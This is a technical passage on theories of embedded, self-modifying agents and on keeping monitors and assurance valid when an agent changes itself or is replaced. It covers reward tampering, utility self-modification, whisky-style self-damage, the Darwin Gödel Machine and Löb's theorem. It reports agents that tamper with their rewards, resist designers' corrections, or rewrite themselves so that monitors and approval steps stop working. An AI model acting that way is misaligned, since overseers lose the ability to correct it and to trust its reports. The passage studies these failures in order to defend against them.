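$$V(\pi_{<t}) := \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

In this formula, $\pi_t$ is the content of the agent's part of memory at step $t$, including its program. The environment $\rho$ gives the probability of each possible content, given the earlier ones. The designers' utility function $u$ scores the sequence so far, and $\gamma_t$ is the weight of step $t$. The designers choose only the initial program $\pi_1$, which can be at most $\tilde l$ bits long. After that, the environment determines everything, including how much the agent can compute.

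For example, suppose the utility is 1 for each day the agent's memory contains a correct ledger, and a program's value is its average expected utility over three days. One program makes no backups and has a 10 per cent chance each day of permanently corrupting the ledger. Its value is (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729)/3, or about 0.81. Another program makes backups, which reduces the daily chance to 2 per cent and raises the value to about 0.96. The formula has no term for making backups, so they affect the value only by changing what the memory is likely to contain.

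An overseer could use this framework to express almost any claim about the agent. If $u$ were 1 on every day that the gate's code remained intact, $V$ would be the expected share of such days. But calculating $V$ requires $\rho$, which now has to describe the hardware as well as the bank and the suppliers. This is a harder form of the world-model problem from guaranteed safe AI. Wyeth and Hutter agree that the theory seems to capture every problem of embedded agents, but because it assumes so little, they are not convinced that it is a useful theory of intelligence.

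### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesian physicalism, published in 2021, starts from a different treatment of uncertainty, in which the agent considers a set of probability distributions and plans for the worst one. If the laboratory knew only that between 5 and 20 per cent of invoices had a misprint, and its agent paid 30 per cent of the misprinted ones, the chance of a bad payment on any invoice would be between 1.5 and 6 per cent, and the agent would plan for 6 per cent.

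In the physicalist version, the agent has hypotheses about the physical world and the results of computations. It also tries to work out which computations the world is running, including its own. An overseer could aim for guarantees that hold for every distribution in the set, much as a proof from a pessimistic world model holds for everything the model allows.

Wyeth finds infra-Bayesianism more promising the more he studies it, and describes it as an attempt to invent algorithms with provably good properties. But he suspects it may be hard to show that its results apply to a superintelligent system that somebody else designed.

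### What each theory changes

| Theory | Parts of the dualistic assumption it drops | Can a computer approximate it? |
|---|---|---|
| Joint AIXI | Fixed program and actions-only response, but only in its beliefs; its plans assume that it will choose every later action | Its predictions, in the limit |
| Reflective AIXI | Actions-only response, in part, because the environment can contain copies and predictors of the agent | Yes, in the limit |
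| Self-AIXI | Fixed program, in part, because the agent is unsure which policy it follows | Yes, in scaled-down form |
| Embedded universal predictive intelligence | Fixed program and actions-only response | Probably in the limit, with a reflective oracle |
| Space-time embedded intelligence | All four | The best program would run on a computer, but there is no practical way to find it |
| Infra-Bayesian physicalism | Most clearly separate computation and actions-only response | Unclear, though the wider research programme looks for usable algorithms |

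The first four theories keep the closed channel. They can represent a fault that changes an action or a percept, but not heat that spoils the samples in an incubator without affecting any later percept. They also give the agent unlimited computing power, so they can't represent the laboratory's gate failing because the agent has overloaded the server.

### Ideal agents and trained networks

A trained network has limited time and memory, and nobody has shown that it reasons like a Bayesian mixture over all programs. Theorems about ideal agents may therefore have little bearing on it. Fallenstein and colleagues accept that perfect reasoners are unrealistic, but defend them as a first approximation that has been useful in statistics, economics and computer science. Leike and colleagues add that computers can approximate their results as closely as desired. Some program therefore comes close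 to the ideal, but training a network might not produce it.

Meulemans and colleagues reply more specifically that foundation models, the large networks behind current AI agents, learn to predict text in which actions and observations alternate, so they predict both together. Many agents are also copies of the same model, which is the situation the theory describes. However, they also say that developers usually train the predictive model further for reward. After that, its probabilities may no longer be the beliefs of a Bayesian predictor, which the theorems require.

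Wyeth no longer thinks the theory of AIXI can directly explain computing limits, because an agent with unlimited computing power has no use for a calculator or a scratchpad. Any agent inside a limited universe is also limited, so he sees a risk that a theory of unlimited agents would be a "theory of nothing". He still thinks some problems, such as an environment that corrupts the agent's code, have little to do with computing limits.

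This defence is reasonable, but it supports using the theories to find possible failures more than using them to certify a particular agent. To use a convergence theorem in its assurance case, the laboratory would need a limit on how long convergence takes and evidence that its agent meets the theorem's assumptions. Without these, it could still test for the possible failures, for instance by checking whether a monitor that runs on the same model as the agent misses more of the agent's bad payments than a monitor that runs on a different one.

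## Agents that can change themselves

In space-time embedded intelligence, the environment determines which version of the agent's program runs next. But the agent can also start a change. The laboratory agent can write files on its server, and some of those files may contain its instructions, its tools or the program that calls its language model. If the agent changes them, engineers will be using a monitor they calibrated on the old agent to check a new one.

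### Learning, deliberate change and accidents

If the agent notices that a supplier's invoices arrive on Mondays and starts to look for them then, it is learning within its original policy. Removing the approval step from its program because payments go faster without it would be deliberate self-modification. Self-modification would be accidental if the agent changed its policy by deleting the file that lists which suppliers need approval, when it only meant to free disk space.

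Everitt and colleagues give similar examples. A humanoid robot might plug itself into a computer terminal to patch its code, and a Mars rover might run into a rock that damages its computer.

A simple bound shows what a monitor can lose. Let $B$ be the set of histories in which a violation gets past the monitor, and suppose engineers have shown that $\nu^{\pi_1}(B) \leq \varepsilon$ for the original policy $\pi_1$. If, after every history, the modified policy $\pi'$ gives each set of actions a probability within $\delta$ of the original one, then over $T$ steps

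$$\nu^{\pi'}(B) \leq \varepsilon + T\delta$$

This bound has the same form as the earlier one for an inaccurate world model, but the error is now in the policy. Suppose the original agent has a 0.1 per cent chance of an undetected violation in a task of 20 steps. A modification that alters one choice in 1,000 raises the upper bound on that chance to 2.1 per cent, and a modification that alters one choice in 20 raises it above 100 per cent, at which point the old calibration no longer provides any guarantee.

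Learning adds nothing to this bound, because the policy is still $\pi_1$. However, a monitor calibrated on the agent's first month may do badly in its sixth if the calibration didn't cover the histories that come with experience.

### Choosing the next policy

To study deliberate changes, Everitt and colleagues give each action two parts:

$$a_t = (\check{a}_t, \pi_{t+1})$$

The first part acts on the world, and the second selects the policy for the next step. An agent that always selects its current policy never modifies itself. In another version of the model, the second part selects the next utility function $u_{t+1}$, which gives each history a score between 0 and 1. The agent then acts to maximise the new scores.

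The model lets an agent change itself in any way at any time, which is more than real agents can do. This is useful for a safety result, because an agent that refrains from harmful changes when it can make all of them should also refrain when it can make only some. But the model leaves out changes that people make to the agent, such as a designer restoring its old program.

Whether an agent changes itself depends on how it values the future. Everitt and colleagues compare three kinds of agent.

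| Agent | Which utility function judges the future? | Which policy does it expect to follow? | Attitude to changing itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have by then | Either its current or its later policy | Wants a utility function that is easier to satisfy |
| Ignorant | Its current one | Its current policy | Indifferent |
| Realistic | Its current one | The policy it will have by then | Avoids changes that its current utility function scores badly |

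With $u_1$ for the original utility function and $\gamma$ for the discount on later utility, the realistic agent values an action at

$$Q(h_{<t}a_t) = \mathbb{E}\big[u_1(h_{1:t}) + \gamma V^{\pi_{t+1}}(h_{1:t})\big]$$

Here $V^{\pi_{t+1}}$ is the value, measured by $u_1$, of following the newly selected policy from then on. The ignorant agent uses the value of its current policy instead. The hedonistic agent replaces $u_1$ with $u_{t+1}$, so it can raise the value of an action by selecting a utility function that assigns higher utility.

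#### The chess agent

Everitt and colleagues imagine a generally intelligent agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. Its utility is the reward it receives for legal moves and wins. A bug in the interface lets the agent type a command that sets its utility to 1 whatever happens.

Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9, so the largest possible total is 10. Honest play earns an average of 0.5 per step, for a total of 5. An agent that always gets full utility has no reason to play well, and its careless moves would earn an average of only 0.1 by the original standard. If we ignore the step it spends typing the command, the three agents reason as follows:

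- *The hedonistic agent* compares 10 for typing the command with 5 for playing on, and types it.
- *The ignorant agent* expects to play the same chess either way, so both options are worth 5. It may type the command or not.
- *The realistic agent* expects its future self to play badly, so the command is worth 1 and playing on is worth 5. It leaves its utility function alone.

Everitt and colleagues conclude that hedonistic agents, which are built to maximise the utility they receive at each step, as in reinforcement learning, have an incentive to modify themselves. After the change, such an agent might not care what happens to it. In the worst case, it would care only about surviving, like the agent with the delusion box, and might be hard to stop. An agent whose designers assumed that its actions can't affect it is typically ignorant of the effects of modifying itself.

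A monitor that tracked the hedonistic agent's own score would show the best results just after the agent changed itself. The monitor would need to score the games itself, by the original standard. The ignorant agent is harder to catch in advance because there is no motive to detect. Its written reasoning could look normal until it damages itself.

### What the safe result assumes

Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will score as well on its original utility function as the first would have. They call the agent's good performance nearly tautological, since the agent maximises the quantity that measures its performance. More usefully, the result covers every optimal policy, including those that choose arbitrarily between equally good changes. An earlier result by Hibbard was limited to agents that change themselves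 only for a strict improvement.

Two policies can have equal value but behave differently. Suppose the laboratory agent can pay through the payment tool or a supplier's website, with equal utility either way. The theorem allows it to switch to a policy that uses the website. A monitor calibrated on calls to the payment tool would then record no payments.

The theorem also assumes that the agent knows which of its actions will change it, and how. An agent that deletes its approval file while trying to free disk space doesn't have this knowledge. Everitt and colleagues want future models to let the agent learn these consequences instead.

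Another assumption is that percepts and utility don't depend on self-modifications, except through what the agent then does. The assumption would fail if a supplier offered a discount to any agent that removed its approval step. A realistic agent might remove the step to get the discount, even if it would never do so otherwise. The same problem arises whenever outsiders can read the agent's program and respond to it.

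The guarantee covers only histories that the agent's own choices produce. When a gate replaces a payment with a question to the manager, the agent enters a history it didn't choose. One of the agent's later policies could behave badly there without contradicting the theorem, so the guarantee may not apply when a monitor intervenes.

Hibbard's version, in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015), also requires enough computing power to calculate the values exactly. An agent that takes its own limits into account has a reason to acquire more memory and processors. Hibbard points out that an agent can't use its current predictions to judge whether a better prediction model would help, so it has to compare models with past observations. He therefore treats improving the model as part of the agent's design rather than as an action the agent selects to gain utility.

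Even if every assumption holds, the agent may be preserving the wrong goal. Everitt and colleagues warn that a realistic agent will resist designers who try to correct a mistaken utility function. If its utility function is supposed to improve through learning, it may turn itself into an agent that no longer learns. It may also stop exploring, since exploration usually reduces utility in the short run.

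### Small mistakes that grow

The theorem also requires the agent to choose perfectly. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, keep the same model but allow the agent's initial choice to fall short of the best possible value by up to $\varepsilon$. Compared with returning to its first policy at step $t$, the agent's expected loss from that step on is then at most

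$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

The proof discounts a loss of $\delta$ at step $t$ to $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$, as valued at step 1. The agent tolerates any loss up to $\varepsilon$ at step 1, so $\delta$ can be as large as $\varepsilon/\gamma^{t-1}$. The other term is the largest total utility that any agent can lose.

Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.99, so the largest total is 100, and the agent's initial choice is within 0.01 of the best.

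| Step | Largest expected loss, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 101 | 0.03 |
| 501 | 1.5 |
| 701 | 11 |
| 901 | 85 |
| 918 and later | 100 |

A single change can cause the whole loss. Suppose the agent adopts a program that works perfectly until step 917 and then does nothing useful. Discounted to step 1, the loss is $100 \times 0.99^{917}$, or just under 0.01, so the agent may accept the program. Heavier discounting makes the problem appear sooner. With $\gamma$ at 0.9 and the error kept at the same fraction of the largest total, the limit allows a complete loss by step 89.

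These are worst cases. Tětek and colleagues show that some agents come close to the bound, but they don't show that typical agents do. They also assume that nobody can correct the agent. The bound requires only that the agent's initial choice be nearly optimal. If someone checks a later version and finds it within 0.01 of the best achievable from that point, the expected loss at that point is again at most 0.01.

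A monitor calibrated over the first 100 steps could therefore miss the problem, because the agent in the example above would behave perfectly for all of them. Repeated checks would catch the fault once it affects behaviour, or earlier if an engineer reads the new program.

Tětek and colleagues find that the effects of imperfect knowledge, by contrast, don't grow over time. An agent that optimises perfectly but has slightly wrong beliefs has no reason to switch to a policy that is worse according to those beliefs. The loss can still be large. If the agent's predictions are off by up to 0.001 at each step and $\gamma$ is 0.99, their upper limit on the loss is about 18 points out of 100. If its utility function is off by 0.001, the limit is only 0.2 points. Because these limits are the same at the start as later, early tests have at least a chance of finding the problem.

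### The whisky-and-gold test

Leike and colleagues designed the whisky test to find out what agents learn when an ordinary action damages their own decision-making. In their gridworld, picking up a gold coin earns 50 points and ends the episode, and every step costs 1 point. Drinking a flask of whisky earns 5 points but raises the agent's exploration rate, the probability that it takes a random action, to 0.9, so it then has trouble reaching the gold. The agent can observe whether it has drunk the whisky. The designers want it to walk around the flask.

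Suppose the path through the whisky takes 6 steps and the path around it takes 8, and that a drunk agent needs 50 steps on average. If we ignore exploration before the drink, the options are worth:

- *Walking around the flask*: 50 − 8 = 42 points.
- *Drinking, then going straight to the gold*: 5 + 50 − 6 = 49 points.
- *Drinking, then acting mostly at random*: 5 + 50 − 50 = 5 points.

As with interruptions, Q-learning ignores the disruption to its later actions, so it estimates a return of 49 for drinking and 42 for walking around, and it drinks. Sarsa accounts for the disruption, which lowers its estimate for drinking to 5, so it walks around.

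The measured results agree. Rainbow, which uses a form of Q-learning, drank the whisky. Leike and colleagues also tested a version of Rainbow that they had changed to learn like Sarsa, and it learned to avoid the whisky and scored higher. They left their other agent, A2C, out of the comparison because it doesn't explore in the way that the whisky alters.

The agents dated from 2017 and had very small neural networks, so the test is weak evidence of how often current language-model agents would damage themselves. The result also depended on how many steps of experience each update used. Leike and colleagues report that ordinary Rainbow quickly learns to avoid the whisky if each update uses three steps instead of one.

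A monitor can easily detect this kind of damage, but only after it has happened. Before the drink, the agent acted at random 20 per cent of the time. One in four random moves matched its preferred move, so it departed from its preference on 15 per cent of moves. After the drink, this rose to 67.5 per cent, a difference that ten moves would usually be enough to reveal. A threshold that suited the agent's earlier behaviour would then produce alarms at most steps.

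### Tampering with the reward function

The chess agent changes its own utility function. A reinforcement-learning agent may instead get its reward from a program on a nearby computer. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) studies what happens when the agent can influence that program or the feedback that trains it. The paper distinguishes this from giving false information to an intact reward program, as the agent with the bucket on its head does. It also excludes cases where the agent exploits a badly written reward without changing it.

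There is a precedent in animals. Rats with an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre became addicted to pressing a button that activated the electrode, and forgot to eat and sleep.

In the main example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a gridworld. At each step, its reward is

$$R_t = \theta_{\text{diamond}} \times (\text{diamonds in the goal area}) + \theta_{\text{rock}} \times (\text{rocks in the goal area})$$

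Each $\theta$ is either +1 or −1. The designers want diamonds and no rocks, but the initial settings are reversed. If the agent visits the user, the user corrects both settings. The agent can also step on two special cells that switch the settings directly.

Suppose there is one diamond and two rocks. With the correct settings, an agent can earn at most 1 point per step. A standard reinforcement-learning agent sets the reward for both rocks and diamonds to +1, pushes everything into the goal area and earns 3. The designers would score this result −1. A monitor that measured success by the reward log would therefore report that the agent had tripled its performance. To avoid this, the monitor needs its own copy of the intended reward, including the user's corrections, and an independent count of rocks and diamonds.

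#### Proposed remedies

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed one remedy while designing a self-improving program called the Gödel machine. At each step, the agent scores possible futures with its current reward function, so it has nothing to gain from changing that function to give higher rewards later. Everitt and colleagues compare two versions of this idea with two designs in which the agent tries to learn what the user wants.

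| Design | How the agent plans | What it does in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Current reward, expecting changes | Predicts how a new reward function would alter its later actions | Avoids the user, keeps the wrong settings and gathers rocks |
| Current reward, ignoring changes | Plans as if its current reward function would guide all its later actions | Lets the user correct it and gathers diamonds |
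| Direct learning | Treats the user's corrections as evidence about the intended reward | Visits the user as soon as possible, then gathers diamonds |
| Counterfactual reward | Uses the reward function that the user would have set if the agent had followed a fixed safe policy | Works out that this function rewards diamonds, and gathers them |

The design that expects changes is again the realistic agent, and it still resists correction. The design that ignores changes plans much like the ignorant agent. Indifference to changes was a fault in the 2016 model because the agent could damage itself by accident, but here it lets the user correct a mistake. Everitt and colleagues say the choice depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it.

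The two designs that learn what the user wants can plan for corrections without resisting them. But agents built this way may seek information too aggressively, and Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that forcefully interrogates its user. Direct learning also requires the designers to specify how the user's feedback relates to the intended reward. A simple specification may assume that the feedback is honest and fail when the agent has tampered with it. The counterfactual design avoids this problem, but the agent must learn how the user would have reacted in a situation that never happened. Both designs can need a lot of computing power.

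The proofs for all four designs assume that the reward function, or the user's feedback, doesn't directly affect the world. Without this assumption, an agent might change its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate. The analysis covers agents that learn while they work. Everitt and colleagues expect many of the results to also apply to agents that gather data and learn in separate phases, but leave the details to later work.

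Each design also changes which behavior a monitor should treat as normal. For example, a monitor calibrated before the user's correction has data only from an agent that gathers rocks. Once the agent gathers diamonds, the monitor may flag the improvement as a fault.

### Coding agents that rewrite their own programs

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine may rewrite any part of its code, but only after proving that the change increases its expected utility. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) consider such proofs impossible in practice for most changes. For instance, a tool for running tests might help one coding agent and confuse another. Their paper, *Darwin Gödel Machine*, therefore replaces the proof with a test.

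The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one simple agent, which consists of a language model, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. Each round has three stages:

1. The system picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few descendants.
2. That agent reads the logs of its own tests, proposes an improvement and edits its own code.
3. The system tests the new version and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

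The weights of the language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in most of the experiments, stay the same throughout. The agent therefore modifies itself only if we count the program that calls the model as part of the agent, in which case it does so in every round.

Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds on each of two sets of programming tasks. On SWE-bench, where agents fix problems in real software projects, the best agent's score rose from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had given themselves more precise editing tools and learned to make several attempts at a task, using another model to choose the best. When Zhang and colleagues had the original agent make every modification, progress soon slowed.

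The improvements also worked with other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original program scored 19.0 per cent on SWE-bench and the improved one scored 59.5 per cent. This suggests that the system had found generally better ways to use a language model, rather than tricks that suited only one.

Zhang and colleagues ran every agent in an isolated environment with a time limit and recorded all changes. No agent could alter the procedure that chose which agents to modify. The researchers report no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour, but the tests that guided the process measured only coding ability. They warn that if a benchmark leaves out safety, repeated self-modification could amplify misalignment over successive generations.

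#### What happens to the monitor's calibration

Suppose engineers had calibrated a gate on the original coding agent. The later agents would cause at least three problems for it.

The new editing tool can replace a single phrase in a file, whereas the old one rewrote the whole file. A judge that had learned to treat large edits as risky might give a dangerous one-line change a low risk score. The gate could refuse every unrecognized tool, but that would block many of the improvements.

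Repeated attempts also give the gate more chances to fail. Suppose it has a 0.1 per cent chance of missing a violation at each tool call. Over a task of 20 calls, the chance of at least one miss is at most 2 per cent. If the improved agent makes three attempts, using 60 calls, that maximum rises to 6 per cent, even if each call is no more dangerous than before.

A good record for one version is also weak evidence about the next. In the SWE-bench run, the new agents at rounds 4 and 56 scored lower than their parents, but the best agent descended from both. The system keeps such versions in its archive because they may lead to better ones. A monitor that keeps the settings used for the parent agent would be least reliable when the system makes an unusual change.

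#### Later systems

Other designs change the agent more often or let it change more of itself. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes three of them. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) discusses a fourth, Hyperagents, and also covers Gödel Agent.

| System | What is different | Consequence for a monitor calibrated on the original agent |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel Agent | Changes its own code while the program is running, including the code that makes the changes | A comparison of the program file with an approved copy may miss a change that exists only in working memory |
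| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Guides the search by the performance of an agent's descendants | Tests of the current version say less about why the system kept it, so the monitor also needs results from its descendants |
| Live-SWE-Agent | Changes its tools in the middle of a task | There may be no pause between versions in which to recalibrate |
| Hyperagents | Can edit the procedure by which it modifies itself | A safety check inside that procedure may disappear, so the check has to run somewhere the agent can't edit |

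These descriptions show that engineers have dropped a restriction that made the Darwin Gödel Machine easier to oversee. Its agents changed only between tests, under a selection procedure they couldn't edit, while Live-SWE-Agent can change itself during a task. The descriptions cover only how the systems work and how well they perform, so they are not evidence that any of the systems has evaded a monitor.

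Zhang and colleagues suggest keeping one part of a self-modifying system unmodifiable, so that it can evaluate the rest and halt it. For the laboratory, this part could be a gate on a separate machine. The gate would also need to detect when the agent has changed. Hibbard suggests that an agent keep secret keys in a small protected memory and use them to verify the contents of its larger, vulnerable memory. The laboratory could adapt this by keeping the key on the gate's machine and using it to mark each approved version of the agent's program and notes. If the agent, an attacker or a faulty disk altered a file, the mark would no longer match, and the gate could send every payment to the manager until someone recalibrated it. If the agent changed its tools several times an hour, the gate would send the manager nearly every payment.

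## Keeping assurance when an agent is replaced by a new version

A gate that detects a changed program can send every payment to the manager until someone recalibrates the gate, but that person must still decide what to base the recalibration on. This problem arises with any successor, whether the agent rewrote itself, helped to build a new agent, or received its supplier's latest language model. Evidence about the old version supports a claim about the new one only if an argument links the two.

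Suppose the laboratory replaces the language model and changes nothing else. The proof that the payment tool refuses amounts above 1,000 euros still holds, because it makes no assumptions about the model. The 3,000 trials without a duplicate payment tested the old model, so they are weak evidence about the new one. Support for the claim that the agent has no other route to the account carries over only in part, because the server is the same but a more capable model may find a route that the old one missed.

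Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, consider it infeasible to understand an AI component well enough to assure it directly, so they recommend trusting it as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler guards. When the agent is replaced, the laboratory then has less of the assurance case to redo, because less of it relies on the agent. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that many guards need AI themselves, for example to recognise other vehicles on the road.

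Small doubts about each link add up. If each revision independently keeps a property with probability 0.99, the property survives 50 revisions with probability

$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$$

To raise the chance that the property survives to 0.99, each revision would have to keep it with probability 0.9998. The calculation also assumes that failures are independent. The chance of survival could be as high as 0.99 if every failure has the same cause, such as a blind spot in the test, but it is only 0.5 if no two failures ever occur together. Where the laboratory can check the current version directly, it doesn't need the chain.

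### The Gödel machine

A proof would make a link much stronger, and the Gödel machine requires one for every rewrite (Schmidhuber, 2003, *Gödel Machines*). The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program, a proof searcher, and axioms that describe the hardware, the initial program, the environment and a utility function. The searcher generates pairs, each with a possible rewrite and a proof. The machine adopts a rewrite when the searcher finds a proof that switching now gives higher expected utility than leaving the program alone. The rewrite can replace anything, including the searcher.

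If the machine keeps its current program, it also keeps searching, so it doesn't accept the first improvement it finds. Suppose a rewrite would let the laboratory agent handle 120 invoices an hour instead of 100, but would delete the searcher. If the axioms imply that another hour of searching will produce a program that handles 150 an hour, the machine waits, because over 1,000 hours the agent would handle about 150,000 invoices by waiting and only 120,000 by switching now. Schmidhuber calls the machine's rewrites globally optimal for this reason.

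As with guaranteed safe AI, the guarantee depends on its assumptions being true. If an axiom about the bank is false, the machine could find a valid proof in favour of a harmful rewrite.

The machine must also ignore every improvement it can't prove. This is a real limitation, because engineers often adopt unproven improvements after testing them. Schmidhuber is not worried by it, because he thinks humans can't do much with such improvements either. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) shows that any gate that accepts only changes with a proof will miss infinitely many genuine improvements. Proving that a new program is better may require proving that the old one fails. If the old program fails by running forever, there may be no such proof.

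### Löb's theorem and the successor

When a rewrite changes the Gödel machine's proof searcher, the machine has to judge a successor that will make its own decisions by proof. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this difficulty in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle.

Let $\Box P$ mean "the system can prove $P$". Löb's theorem applies to any standard proof system that can do arithmetic. It states that if the system proves $\Box P \to P$, it also proves $P$. Demski and Garrabrant write it as

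$$\Box(\Box P \to P) \to \Box P$$

The statement $\Box P \to P$ says that if the system proves $P$, then $P$ is true. We might expect a reliable system to accept this for every $P$, but the theorem implies that it can do so only for statements it already proves. The proof uses a sentence $L$ that refers to itself:

1. Construct $L$ so that the system proves $L \leftrightarrow (\Box L \to P)$. In words, $L$ says "if I am provable, then $P$".
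2. If $L$ is provable, then so is $\Box L \to P$. A provable $L$ also makes $\Box L$ provable, so $P$ is provable. The system can follow this reasoning, so it proves $\Box L \to \Box P$.
3. Suppose the system also proves $\Box P \to P$. Together with step 2, this gives $\Box L \to P$.
4. But $\Box L \to P$ is equivalent to $L$, so the system has proved $L$. It can then prove $\Box L$, and therefore $P$.

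Now suppose the laboratory agent takes an action only after proving that the action is safe. It is considering a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same proof system. Let $S(b)$ mean "action $b$ is safe".

1. By reading the successor's program, the agent can prove that if the successor takes action $b$, then $\Box S(b)$.
2. To approve the successor, the agent has to prove that if the successor takes action $b$, then $S(b)$.
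3. The obvious way to get from the first statement to the second is to prove $\Box S(b) \to S(b)$.
4. By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove this only if it can also prove $S(b)$.
5. The agent therefore needs its own proof that $b$ is safe, unless it can prove that the successor won't take $b$. It needs this for every action the successor might consider.

The agent can't avoid this by adopting "whatever I can prove safe is safe" as a general rule within the same system. By Löb's theorem, it could then prove that every action $b$ is safe, including a payment of 4,200 euros.

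The requirement in step 5 defeats the purpose of building a better successor, which should find good actions that the current agent hasn't thought of. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares want an agent's reasoning about its future versions to be reliable even if those versions are far more intelligent. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) similarly makes it a principle that a theory of trust must allow for an agent that can't predict what its successor will do.

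The obstacle applies to general trust in a successor's reasoning. It does not prevent the agent or an engineer from proving a specific fact about the successor, such as that its payment tool rejects large amounts.

### Ways round the obstacle and their costs

#### Weaker successors

A system can prove that a weaker one is reliable. Call the basic system $T_0$, and let each $T_{k+1}$ be $T_k$ with the added axiom that everything $T_k$ proves is true. An agent that uses $T_{50}$ can then trust a successor that uses $T_{49}$. But each successor can prove less than the one before. After 50 replacements, the agent uses $T_0$ and can't approve another successor this way.

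An endless sequence of systems, each trusting the next, never runs out, but it can put off an important task forever. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) call this the procrastination paradox. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, they studied self-modifying agents in a model based on formal logic and found that simple approaches either prevent the agent from justifying obviously safe rewrites or allow this endless delay.

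Suppose the laboratory agent must eventually pay an invoice. It reasons that tomorrow's version will either pay the invoice or have a proof that a later version will. It trusts that proof, so it waits. Every later version reasons the same way, and the invoice stays unpaid. A monitor could never report a violation, because "eventually pays" is a liveness property.

#### Trust based on probability

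Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, so an agent that reasons with probabilities may be able to trust its successor. Demski and colleagues use this idea to ask when an agent has no reason to change its later decisions. Their agents follow *updateless decision theory*, which means they choose the action they would have wanted to commit to before observing anything.

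In the simplest case, the agent chooses its whole policy at once. For every policy that includes a self-modification, another policy produces the same outward behaviour without one. If reward depends only on outward behaviour, the two are equally good, so the agent has no reason to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because one calculation settles every decision, so the agent never has to trust a later version that will do its own thinking.

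Demski and colleagues' more realistic theorem covers an agent that chooses one action at a time and doesn't know what it will do later. Under strong assumptions, such an agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. Each modification can change the agent's response to only one observation, and the agent must rate its later choice at least as highly as it would if it knew what that choice was. They compare the second assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is.

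They call their results mathematical sketches. The theorem allows ties, so an agent could still make a change it considers neither better nor worse. The theorem also covers only changes to an agent's own decisions, so the laboratory couldn't use it to approve a new language model from a supplier.

#### Logical induction

The assumption about chess moves is unrealistic because a real agent has limited time to think. *Logical induction*, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, is a theory of beliefs for agents with this limit. The usual test of rational beliefs is that no bookmaker could offer you a set of bets that is certain to take your money. This test is too strict for them, because a bookmaker who can calculate more will always find such bets. Logical induction requires only that the bets be hard to find.

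Demski and colleagues say that the resulting beliefs have many of the properties an agent needs to reason about itself. But a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, which is a serious problem for a decision theory that relies on what the agent would have wanted at the start. The inductor also has probabilities for only finitely many statements at any time, and a full description of its own beliefs is too long to be one of them, so the agent can't average over the beliefs it might have later. Demski and colleagues conjecture that some additional conditions would solve these problems, but they had not proved this as of 2025.

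### Testing each new version

Most developers test a new version instead of trying to prove it safe. By the $3/n$ bound, the laboratory needs 3,000 clean trials to support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, so testing 50 versions from scratch takes 150,000 trials. It can reuse old tasks instead of writing new ones, but it has to run the new agent on them. It also can't count the results as fresh evidence if anyone used those tasks to design or choose the new version.

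#### An error budget for all revisions

Testing many changes makes it more likely that a useless one will pass. If 50 proposed changes bring no improvement and each still has a 5 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.95^{50}$, or about 92 per cent.

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace Schmidhuber's proof with a statistical test and set one error budget $\delta$ for all the tests together. The $k$-th test may wrongly accept a change with probability at most

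$$\alpha_k = \frac{\delta}{k(k+1)}$$

With $\delta = 0.05$, the first test gets 0.025, the second about 0.008 and the fiftieth about 0.00002. The total never exceeds 0.05, however long the agent keeps improving, so the chance that it ever adopts a change that isn't an improvement is at most 5 per cent.

Later tests need more evidence because they have a smaller share of the budget. According to one of Wu and colleagues' formulas, about 9,500 tasks are enough for the first test to accept a true gain of 5 percentage points at least 90 per cent of the time, and about 18,500 are enough for the fiftieth.

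In one experiment, a program repeatedly changed its own settings for solving numerical problems. When it adopted changes after a quick check on eight tasks, 76.5 per cent of 2,000 runs included at least one change that was not an improvement. With the shared error budget, no runs did, but the program needed about nine times as many evaluations. With a separate 5 per cent error limit for each test, the program also made no errors and needed slightly fewer evaluations than with the shared budget. In four simulated settings, the shared budget led to fewer errors than separate limits, but final performance was worse because the agent rejected more of the useful changes.

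An experiment with an image classifier shows why fresh evidence matters. Wu and colleagues' system trained three variants, chose one that scored 0.43 percentage points higher than the current version on development images, then compared the two on 25,000 fresh draws from a separate pool. The gain disappeared, so the system kept the current version.

The guarantee holds only if the agent cannot change the test, the confirmation data or the record of how much budget it has used. It also covers only the chosen score, so the laboratory could not tell from a higher speed score whether the agent makes duplicate payments.

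#### When the score and the goal diverge

Moser and colleagues prove more generally that no automatic gate that always reaches a decision can accept every genuine improvement and nothing else. For any such gate, there is a program that runs the gate on itself, then does badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it, so the gate is wrong either way. Adding randomness doesn't help, and keeping the gate secret only makes such a program harder to find.

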